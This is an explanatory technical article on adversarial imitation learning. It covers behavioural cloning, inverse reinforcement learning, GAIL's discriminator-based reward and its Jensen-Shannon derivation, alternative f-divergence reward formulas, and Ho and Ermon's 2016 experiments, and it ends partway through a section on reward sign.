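# Adversarial imitation learning: using a discriminator as the reward, with and without the expert's actions

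## What problem is adversarial imitation learning meant to solve?

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program to imitate recorded behaviour from an expert, which may be a person or another program. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Meanwhile, the learner's policy, its rule for choosing actions, learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the first of these methods, GAIL. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the arrival of adversarial training as a turning point for imitation learning, which is used in areas from robotics and driving to health care and text generation.

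### A task that is easier to show than to score

Suppose a two-legged robot has to learn to walk. Reinforcement learning can train it without anyone programming each movement. The robot tries things out, and a formula called the reward function returns a number after every action. A designer has to write that formula. Forward speed is an obvious candidate, but a robot can score well on speed by lurching or hopping. So the designer adds penalties for a tilted torso and for wasted energy, and has to decide how much each should weigh against speed.

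Showing the robot what walking looks like may be much less work. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) notes that a teacher can often demonstrate a behaviour to a robot more easily than engineer it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the same motivation, with robotic grasping as its example. *Physical AI* (2026) mentions gripping a wet cup, which most people can do with the right firmness, though few could write that firmness down as a formula.

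The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state, s, is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next; for the walker, that includes its joint angles and velocities. An action, a, is what the policy chooses, here a set of torques on the joints. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After an action the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

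r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest expected discounted return, and it does so by acting, since the learner does not know the environment's rules in advance.

An imitation learner has no reward to learn from. In Ho and Ermon's setting, it has a fixed set of the expert's states and actions and can train in the environment, but it cannot query the expert.

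### Copying the actions

The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the expert's action from the state. Training minimises a loss such as −log π(a|s), averaged over the recorded pairs. This loss is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. Cloning needs no reward and no practice. Osa and colleagues describe an early example, ALVINN, a driving system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. Its neural network had one hidden layer of five units and mapped camera images to driving actions, and the system drove across North America.

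The weakness is that the walker learns what the expert does only in states the expert visited. If the walker puts a foot down slightly too far to the left, which the expert never did, no recording shows how to recover. The policy's next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the state after that is even less like the recorded ones. Through this process, called compounding error, the robot can fall even though its predictions on the recorded states were nearly perfect.

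Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the policy's shortfall grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The bound is quadratic because the chance of erring at some point is about Tε, and an error from which the policy cannot recover may spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per episode if its errors did no further harm, but the bound allows 10. On some problems, a cloned policy's shortfall does grow quadratically.

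*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) points out that an action error may be easy to recover from in some states and lead to failure in others, but the standard cloning loss weights all recorded states equally. For the walker, a mistimed arm swing probably matters less than a badly placed foot.

Foster and colleagues argue that the classical analysis is too pessimistic for a common case. If the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, and a single policy serves at every time step, then cloning with the logarithmic loss given above needs a number of demonstrations that grows only linearly with T, even when every step carries a reward. If the expert's choices are partly random, growth is still quadratic in the worst case. They also trained cloned policies on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, for episodes of different lengths. With total reward put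 on a common scale, the gap to the expert did not widen as episodes grew longer. Compounding error is therefore a hazard of cloning but not inevitable. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, too, cloning performed satisfactorily on a simulated walker once it had enough recordings.

One remedy is to have the expert label more data. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm, the learner acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. Mistakes then grow roughly linearly with T, provided the expert could have recovered from the learner's errors within a few steps. But the expert must remain available during training and be able to label unusual states, for example by specifying which torques to apply to a half-fallen robot. If the demonstrations are old recordings, the expert may no longer be available.

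### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, or nearly so. A policy can then train on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon note that compounding error is not an issue for this method, because the reward ranks entire trajectories instead of fitting single decisions. An early mistake lowers the rewards that follow, and the policy gets to practise in the states the mistake leads to. A reward can also apply in situations the demonstrations do not cover. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose footstep planner used a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) recovered from demonstrations, which let the planning strategy generalise to different terrain.

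The drawback is the amount of computation. Ho and Ermon begin from a version called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Written with rewards in place of their costs, it solves

max over r of [ J(expert, r) − max over π of ( J(π, r) + H(π) ) ]

Here J(π, r) is the expected discounted return of policy π under reward r, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The outer maximum is taken over rewards, to find one that favours the expert over other policies. The inner maximum is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and early algorithms solved it again for every candidate reward. They trained a policy, compared it with the expert, adjusted the reward, and trained again. If training a walker once takes a million steps of practice and the reward needs two hundred adjustments, the total is two hundred million steps.

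Ho and Ermon questioned whether it was worth recovering the reward first. People often want the policy itself, and many papers on inverse reinforcement learning evaluate their algorithms by the resulting actions.

### Comparing behaviour by counting visits

Skipping the reward requires some other way to say that a policy behaves like the expert. Cloning measures agreement on actions in the recorded states, which leaves out where the policy ends up. The occupancy measure takes in both:

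ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The sum counts how often the policy visits state s, discounting later visits, and the factor in front divides those visits among the actions.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives a two-state world small enough to work through by hand. We can place the walker in this world, where it stands on either firm ground or sand and can move or stay in both places. From firm ground, moving takes it to the sand with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it was. From the sand, moving takes it to firm ground with probability 0.6, while staying always works. There is food on the sand, so staying there earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

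Let the expert always move when on firm ground and always stay when on sand, starting on firm ground with γ = 0.9. Write x for its discounted visits to firm ground. The initial visit counts 1, and each visit leads to another one step later with probability 0.2, so x = 1 + 0.9 × 0.2x, which gives x = 1.22. All discounted visits together come to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, which leaves 8.78 for the sand. (Dividing everything by 10 would turn the counts into probabilities.)

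Now take a learner that copies the expert perfectly on firm ground but moves one time in ten on sand. From sand it returns to firm ground with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 per step. The equation becomes x = 1 + 0.9 × (0.2x + 0.06(10 − x)), so x = 1.76.

| Discounted visits | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ground, move | 1.22 | 1.76 |
| Firm ground, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Sand, stay | 8.78 | 7.41 |
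| Sand, move | 0 | 0.82 |

The learner makes no mistakes on firm ground, but its actions on the sand cause it to spend 44% more discounted time on firm ground than the expert does. Comparing actions in each state would miss this difference in time.

Two properties make the occupancy measure a good target. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up gives the expected discounted return, here 8.78 for the expert and 7.41 for the learner. Policies with equal occupancy measures therefore earn equal returns under any reward whatever, including one that nobody has managed to write down. And each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a known theorem on which Ho and Ermon build. To recover the policy, divide each entry by the total for its state: 7.41/(7.41 + 0.82) gives back the learner's 0.9 probability of staying on sand. (For a state that the policy never reaches, the division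 is 0/0, but what the policy would do there has no effect on its behaviour.)

A real walker has far too many states for anyone to fill in such a table. But we can sample the policy's state-action pairs by running it and recording what happens, and the demonstrations are samples of the expert's. The task is then to make the policy's samples look as if they came from the same source as the expert's.

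### A classifier in place of the reward

Goodfellow and colleagues had tackled that task in 2014 with the generative adversarial network, which soon became popular for producing images. It has two neural networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which takes a generated or real image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator more often classifies its images as real. When even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones. Ho and Ermon replaced the generator with the policy and the images with state-action pairs.

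One part of the method does not carry over. A generated image is a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so calculus can trace how a small change in any weight would change the discriminator's output, and the generator's training follows that gradient. With the walker, the environment stands in between: motors, floor, gravity. The learner can run the environment but cannot differentiate it. So the policy gets the discriminator's output as a plain number, a reward, and improves by reinforcement learning. The gradient in Ho and Ermon's policy update is, apart from an optional entropy term, an average of

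∇ log π(a|s) × Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the discounted sum of the discriminator's scores from that action onwards. Only the policy has to be differentiable. And because Q looks ahead, an action loses credit if it takes the walker, several steps later, into a posture the expert never showed. Cloning has no such signal.

Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round; most modern implementations, as Santana notes, use the labels given here.) One round of training then has four steps:

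1. Act: run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator: label the expert's pairs 1 and the policy's pairs 0, and adjust D to reduce its loss, which is −log D(s,a) on an expert pair and −log(1 − D(s,a)) on a policy pair.
3. Score the samples: convert D's output on each of the policy's pairs into a reward, for example −log(1 − D(s,a)), which rises with D.
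4. Update the policy: take a reinforcement learning step that raises the discounted return of those rewards, and start again from step 1.

Santana uses invented scores to illustrate how policy and discriminator updates alternate. A stretch of the learner's behaviour scores 0.3, a policy update raises the score to 0.7, and retraining the discriminator lowers it to 0.5. In GAIL the policy takes one limited step per round, whereas the early inverse reinforcement learning algorithms solved a whole reinforcement learning problem between reward updates. The learner still needs a great deal of practice in the environment, which takes computing time in a simulator and can be risky on a physical robot.

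## Why does rewarding a policy for fooling a classifier reproduce the expert's behaviour?

The policy's reward comes from a discriminator trained to reduce classification errors, and none of the four steps above measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the expert's. The reward is still related to imitation because the best possible discriminator encodes, for every state-action pair, how much more often the expert produces it than the policy does. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this for image generators in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and the proof also holds for state-action pairs.

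### The best possible discriminator

Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_π for the policy's, and divide both by their total, 1/(1 − γ), so that each adds up to 1 and is a probability distribution. Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of samples from the two. Minimising its loss then amounts to maximising

V(π, D) = Σ [ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ]

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. If D is free to take any value between 0 and 1 at each pair, we can maximise each term of the sum separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(s,a) to zero gives

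ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D) = 0, and so D* = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

For example, if the expert produces a pair three times as often as the policy does, three-quarters of the training samples of that pair are the expert's, so the best estimate of the probability that it came from the expert is 0.75. D* is undefined for pairs that neither the expert nor the policy ever produces, and it needs no value there.

Dividing D* by 1 − D* leaves ρ_E/ρ_π, the density ratio. The logit of the optimal discriminator is therefore

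ℓ* = log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π)

The logit is positive for pairs that the policy produces too rarely and negative for pairs that it produces too often. (If training used twice as many policy samples as expert samples, every logit would be lower by log 2.) Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use this result to split each method in this family into two parts: estimating the density ratio and choosing a formula that turns it into a reward.

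In the two-state walker example, the discriminator's output depends on how often the learner visits a state as well as on what it does there. On firm ground the learner always did what the expert does, yet D* is 0.41, because the learner makes 1.76 discounted visits there and the expert makes 1.22. On the sand, D* is 0.54 for staying and 0 for moving, since the expert never moves when on the sand. The walker is therefore penalised on firm ground, where its choice of action needs no correction. But Q(s,a) includes later rewards, so the correction happens on the sand instead. Moving from the sand earns little in itself and often leads to firm ground, where the next rewards are lower too.

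### From classification to divergence

Now put D* back into the discriminator's objective. Let M = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2 be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then D* = ρ_E/(2M) and 1 − D* = ρ_π/(2M), and the objective becomes

V(π, D*) = −log 4 + Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E/M) + Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π/M)

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, under one distribution, of the log of its ratio to another. Half of the two sums together is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, which gives Goodfellow and colleagues' result:

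V(π, D*) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(ρ_E, ρ_π)

The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are equal and only then. Its maximum is log 2, about 0.69, when they have no pair in common. V therefore runs from −1.39, where D* is one half everywhere, up to 0, where the discriminator never errs. (Ho and Ermon leave the half out of their definition, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is twice this one.)

The score of the best possible classifier measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the expert's. A policy that minimises this score has the same occupancy measure as the expert. Since only one policy can produce a given occupancy measure, the policy acts as the expert does in every state the expert reaches.

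### Why the discriminator's output can serve as a reward

To imitate the expert, the policy therefore has to reduce V(π, D*). This quantity depends on the policy through both ρ_π and D*, since the optimal discriminator changes when the policy does. The dependence through D* seems to be a problem, because the learner would have to work out how the discriminator will respond to each change in the policy.

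For a small step it drops out. D* is the maximum of V for the current policy, and at a maximum a slight change in D makes no first-order difference to V. That leaves only the direct effect, with D* held fixed:

∇ V(π, D*) = ∇ Σ ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D*(s,a))

The expert's term drops out because it does not depend on the policy. The sum on the right is the average of log(1 − D*) over the policy's behaviour. Its negative is the policy's expected discounted return under the reward −log(1 − D*), apart from the constant factor 1 − γ. So one policy-gradient step that raises this return is also a gradient step down the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

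The equivalence holds only at the policy for which D* was the optimum. After the step, D* is out of date.

### A worked example

Suppose that in one state the expert picks action a 80% of the time and action b 20%, while the policy picks each half the time. Then D* is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for a and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for b. The logits are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for a and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for b.

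The reward −log(1 − D*) is 0.956 for a and 0.336 for b, a difference of 0.62. Raising the policy's probability of a from 0.50 to 0.51 should therefore raise its expected reward by 0.0062 and lower twice the JSD by about as much. Calculated directly, twice the JSD falls from 0.1013 to 0.0952, or by 0.0061.

The next table refits the optimal discriminator for several policies.

| Policy's probability of a | D* for a | D* for b | Logit for a | Logit for b | JSD |
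|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.051 |
| 65% | 0.552 | 0.364 | 0.21 | −0.56 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.010 |
| 100% | 0.444 | 1.000 | −0.22 | infinite | 0.075 |

When the policy chooses a less than 80% of the time, a gets a higher reward than b, and the policy shifts towards a. Above 80%, b gets the higher reward and the policy shifts back. At 80/20 both logits are zero, so both actions get the same reward, −log(1 − 0.5) = 0.69. The policy then stops shifting, because only differences in reward between actions can move it.

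Suppose instead that we froze the discriminator fitted at 50/50 and trained the policy until its reward stopped rising. Action a has the higher logit and the higher reward, so the policy would end up choosing a every time. As *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) observes, the objective is linear in the generator's distribution when the discriminator is fixed, so it doesn't reward keeping a mixture. At 100% a the JSD is 0.075, which is worse than the 0.051 at the start. If we then refitted the discriminator and maximised the reward again, the policy would switch to choosing b every time, where the JSD is 0.42.

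The frozen reward initially moves the policy toward the expert's behaviour, but maximising it fully leads to a different policy. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof therefore requires small updates to the generator, with the discriminator at its optimum before each one.

### What inverse reinforcement learning was doing all along

Ho and Ermon reached the same objective from inverse reinforcement learning. They asked which policy results from inferring a reward from the expert and then running reinforcement learning on it, and whether one could find that policy directly.

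The first stage is the maximum causal entropy problem set out earlier, written with costs, c = −r, and with a regulariser ψ added, a convex function that attaches a penalty to each candidate cost function. Some such term is needed because the problem is otherwise badly underdetermined. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that one could assign almost any reward to trajectories the expert never produced, provided they end up worth less than the expert's own. With the regulariser, the first stage solves

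max over c of [ min over π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_E[c] − ψ(c) ]

where E_π[c] and E_E[c] are the expected discounted costs of the policy and the expert, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. (From here on the occupancy measures are the original, undivided ones.) Ho and Ermon proved that reinforcement learning on the resulting cost function yields the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

where ψ*, called the convex conjugate of ψ, is

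ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of [ Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a) − ψ(c) ]

The sum is the policy's expected cost minus the expert's. ψ* is the largest value this difference can take over all cost functions, after subtracting each cost function's penalty. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore pushes the policy's occupancy measure towards the expert's, and the choice of ψ determines how closeness is measured.

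The proof shows that the cost function and the policy can be chosen in either order. Inverse reinforcement learning chooses the cost function first, anticipating the best policy for that cost, while matching the expert directly means choosing the policy first, anticipating the worst cost function for that policy. Both orders lead to the same saddle point because the objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost. At the saddle point, neither the cost function nor the policy can be improved against the other. Inverse reinforcement learning finds this cost function, and reinforcement learning on it then finds the policy.

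The convexity holds for occupancy measures but not for policies themselves. A table of discounted visits is valid if no entry is negative and if, for each state, the visits equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so any average of two valid tables is also valid. The entropy term is strictly concave in the table, so each cost function has only one best policy.

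### Choosing the regulariser

If ψ is constant, it penalises every cost function equally. Any mismatch between the two occupancy measures, however slight, can then be multiplied by an arbitrarily large cost, so ψ* is infinite unless the policy reproduces the expert's visits exactly at every state-action pair. The costs act as shadow prices on the constraints ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a), and the older algorithms that re-solved a reinforcement learning problem after each change of reward were adjusting these prices until the constraints held.

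Exact matching is the right aim when ρ_E is fully known, but it fails when ρ_E is estimated from recordings. Four recordings of a simulated hopping robot, with 50 state-action pairs each, contain only 200 pairs, and the robot's state has 11 continuous dimensions. Because the recordings are short, the estimate of ρ_E is zero for every posture outside those 200 pairs, and the policy can't match it exactly if it ever enters one. A large environment also has too many pairs for an algorithm to handle a constraint on each.

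Earlier methods known as apprenticeship learning avoid this by allowing only a narrow class of cost functions, such as weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features. In Ho and Ermon's terms, these methods use a ψ that is zero inside the class and infinite outside it. For the walker, the features might be forward speed and torso tilt. The policy then has to match the expert's behaviour only as measured by those features, which is feasible in large environments. However, two quite different gaits can have the same average speed and tilt. If no cost function in the class explains the expert's behaviour, the method may not recover it.

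GAIL's regulariser allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and charges it the average over the expert's pairs of

−c − log(1 − eᶜ)

The formula looks arbitrary until we write the cost as c = log(1 − D), which is possible for any negative number with a suitable D between 0 and 1. The charge becomes −log(1 − D) − log D. Put into the definition of ψ*, the contribution of each pair is

(ρ_π − ρ_E) log(1 − D) + ρ_E [ log D + log(1 − D) ] = ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

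which is the discriminator's objective. Maximising over cost functions has become training a classifier, and the policy's objective is, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus the entropy term. The charge is lowest at D = 1/2 and rises steeply as the cost of an expert pair approaches zero. Since it is an average over the expert's data, it adapts to whatever recordings there are, which a fixed class of features cannot do. (Ho and Ermon show that other classification losses lead by the same route to other f-divergences, a family of distances built from the density ratio.)

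GAIL multiplies the entropy by a weight λ ≥ 0. Any positive weight pulls the policy away from exact imitation and towards randomness. In the 80/20 example, treated as a one-step choice, the policy would choose action a about 76% of the time with λ = 0.1. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all their experiments except some on one task.

### The algorithm

GAIL runs the four-step loop described earlier with one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator. In each round, the discriminator takes one gradient step to reduce its classification loss, and its updated output D is used to compute the rewards −log(1 − D). The policy then takes one trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) step along the policy gradient given earlier plus λ times the entropy gradient.

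TRPO is a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the sampled states. Ho and Ermon chose it because estimates of the policy gradient are noisy, and a step without this limit could ruin the policy. The limit also helps because, as the 80/20 example shows, the reward is reliable only near the policy for which the discriminator was fitted.

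A single gradient step does not train the discriminator to its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that training it fully in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would cause overfitting. They instead rely on the discriminator staying near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly.

GAIL's training loop has changed little since it was introduced. Chirra and colleagues (2025) still use GAIL as a baseline for new methods, but their version replaces TRPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

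### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run using 17 controls. They trained each expert with TRPO on the task's true reward, recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs, and varied how many trajectories the learners received. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning with linear features. Every policy had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and GAIL and the apprenticeship methods had equal amounts of practice.

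Some of the average returns, with GAIL's entropy weight at zero, were:

| Task | Expert trajectories | Cloning | GAIL | Expert | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 14 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | −282 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 | −282 |
| Walker | 11 | 5,947 | 6,850 | 6,717 | 1 |
| Walker | 18 | 1,264 | 6,965 | 6,717 | 1 |
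| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 123 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 | 123 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 | −43.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 | −43.2 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the larger locomotion tasks, whatever the number of trajectories. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset, while cloning stayed below 0.6 even with 240 trajectories. The apprenticeship methods did well on some tasks, including Hopper, but on Ant, a four-legged robot, they did worse than a random policy, as one might expect if the features could not express the expert's behaviour.

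On Reacher, by contrast, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, cloning beat GAIL. With four trajectories, cloning came fairly close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than a random policy. A small entropy weight raised GAIL's score from −67 to −32, still far behind cloning. Cloning needs no exploration, and its errors may have little chance to compound over a short reaching movement.

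The averages for the larger tasks may be less reliable because each covers 50 trajectories from what appears to be a single trained policy, whereas the smaller tasks and Reacher had seven training runs. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 5,947 to 1,264 with more data, probably because of chance in training.

Return is also an indirect measure of imitation. Equal occupancy measures give equal returns, so a policy that scores well above its expert, as GAIL did on HalfCheetah with 25 trajectories, has not reproduced the expert's behaviour exactly. It may have learned slightly better behaviour, but the theory above does not explain why.

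GAIL needed little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Hopper it used 200 state-action pairs from the expert and 25 million from its own policy. On Humanoid it used 75 million of its own. Ho and Ermon report that this amount of interaction was comparable to what TRPO had needed to train the experts with the true reward. They suggested reducing it by starting from a policy trained with behavioural cloning.

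### What the proof assumes

The derivation needs an optimal discriminator, exact optimisation of the policy and unlimited expert data. GAIL has none of the three.

A discriminator that takes one gradient step per round lags behind the policy, so its logit only estimates the log density ratio. The argument for ignoring the discriminator's response is also weaker, because it assumes that D maximises V. When Chirra and colleagues state that this family of methods converges to a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert, they accordingly assume a discriminator trained to its optimum at each iteration.

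For the policy, the theory relies on convexity in the space of occupancy measures, but the algorithm updates the weights of a neural network. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, states that results which depend on convexity do not apply to these updates. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, note that the general guarantee for GAIL is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be the expert's.

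Guan and colleagues prove more under added conditions. Their algorithms fit the reward to a set accuracy before each policy step, in environments with finitely many states and actions, and the objective must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Then several common policy updates, TRPO among them, reach the global optimum, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. A suitable regulariser can supply the concavity, but a neural-network discriminator does not have it automatically. (Whether training settles at all in practice is a separate difficulty.)

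The shortage of expert data is the most awkward of the three. Suppose we took the 200 recorded Hopper pairs as the whole of ρ_E and trained a discriminator with unlimited flexibility. It would output 1 on those pairs and 0 on everything else, the JSD would be log 2 for practically any policy, and the reward would give the policy no direction for improvement. The constant regulariser has the same problem. GAIL avoids it in practice because a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, gives similar outputs for similar postures, so a pair close to the expert's gets some credit. The derivation of D* doesn't account for this, since it lets every pair have its own value.

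In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) work out how much data a related algorithm needs when both demonstrations and practice are finite. The algorithm also trains the policy against a learned reward, but it builds a model of the environment as well. To come within ε of the expert's return, on a scale where total reward lies between 0 and 1, it needs a number of demonstrations proportional to σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the expert's return. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations, but the algorithm needs far fewer when the expert's return hardly varies. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on σ² and ε that holds however much the learner practises.

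## Which function of the discriminator's output should serve as the reward?

The Jensen-Shannon derivation gives the reward −log(1 − D), but other formulas can also turn the same discriminator's logit ℓ into a reward. The formula determines which mistakes the policy corrects first. In tasks where an episode can end early, it can also affect whether the policy imitates the expert at all.

### Four formulas

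Two of the four best-known formulas use the softplus function, softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large.

| Reward | Written with D | Divergence | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softplus(ℓ) | −log(1 − D) | Jensen-Shannon | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| −softplus(−ℓ) | log D | no standard name | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| ℓ | log D − log(1 − D) | reverse Kullback-Leibler | −2 | 0 | 2 |
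| −ℓ·exp(ℓ) | −[D/(1 − D)]·log[D/(1 − D)] | forward Kullback-Leibler | 0.27 | 0 | −14.78 |

At ℓ = −2 the policy produces a pair 7.4 times as often as the expert does, and at ℓ = 2 the reverse is true.

GAIL's softplus(ℓ) is nearly flat for negative logits and steep for positive ones. It draws the policy towards pairs that the policy produces too rarely, but gives almost the same reward to a bad pair as to a much worse one. The alternative −softplus(−ℓ), which papers also call GAIL, is steep for negative logits instead, so the policy mainly learns to avoid pairs it produces too often. The plain logit ℓ is the sum of these two formulas and treats both kinds of error alike. It is the reward of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which is also meant to recover the expert's own reward.

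Unlike the others, the last formula peaks at ℓ = −1, where the policy already produces the pair 2.7 times as often as the expert, and it drops steeply once ℓ is positive. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) proposed it as FAIRL in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. They suggest that it makes the policy cover the expert's behaviour starting with things the expert seldom does.

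### The divergence behind each formula

Write u for the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, with both occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. An f-divergence has the form

D_f = Σ ρ_π(s,a) f(u(s,a))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The general method of Ghasemipour and colleagues turns each f into a reward, which in terms of the ratio is

r = u f′(u) − f(u)

With the optimal discriminator held fixed, a policy-gradient step on this reward is a gradient-descent step on the divergence. For example, f(u) = −log u gives the reward log u − 1, which is the logit minus a constant. The f for the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives softplus(ℓ), up to a constant.

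The slope of r is u f″(u), which is never negative because f is convex. So every reward obtained this way rises with the density ratio, and any smooth formula that rises with the ratio belongs to some f. For log D, the divergence works out as twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the even mixture M to the expert. (Ghasemipour and colleagues list log D under Jensen-Shannon, but the gradient of that divergence calls for −log(1 − D).)

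The forward Kullback-Leibler divergence averages log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the expert's behaviour, so it is large when the policy misses something the expert does. The reverse divergence averages log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the policy's behaviour, so it is large when the policy does something the expert avoids. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the policy can represent only one cluster of routes. Minimising the forward divergence spreads that cluster over both sides and the obstacle between them, while minimising the reverse divergence tends to settle on one side. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) favour the reverse divergence in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, arguing that copying one of the expert's ways of doing a task is often enough and that behavioural cloning and GAIL often interpolate between those ways.

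The forward divergence has f(u) = u log u, and the rule gives u as the reward. The average of u over the policy's own samples is 1 for any policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that this reward provides no learning signal and replaced it with −ℓ·exp(ℓ), whose average is exactly the negative of the forward divergence.

However, a policy update holds the reward fixed, so the averages are misleading. In the earlier example, the expert picks action a 80% of the time and the policy picks it 50% of the time. The ratio u is 1.6 for a and 0.4 for b, so the reward that seemed uninformative would correctly push the policy towards a. The replacement is −0.75 for a and 0.37 for b, which would push the policy away from the expert.

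FAIRL nevertheless scored higher than the logit reward in 9 of 12 comparisons in its first tests, which covered four simulated locomotion tasks with 4, 16 or 32 expert trajectories and three training runs per setting. This may be because its formula rises with ℓ below ℓ = −1, as the others do, so a policy still far from the expert is rewarded for moving closer. Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned each method separately, and say that either can score higher with enough tuning.

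FAIRL is also harder to tune. Its logit was capped at 10, where the reward is about −220,000. A broader comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), found FAIRL much worse than the other three formulas, though clipping the reward helped. The plain logit did best there with demonstrations from trained policies, while −log(1 − D) did better with human ones. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the logit for both GAIL and AIRL. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* reports that varying the f-divergence causes numerical instability when the recordings lack the expert's actions.

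### How the sign of the reward changes the task

The rule for r determines the reward only up to an additive constant. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so their ranking stays the same. If an episode can end, the policy affects how many times it receives the constant.

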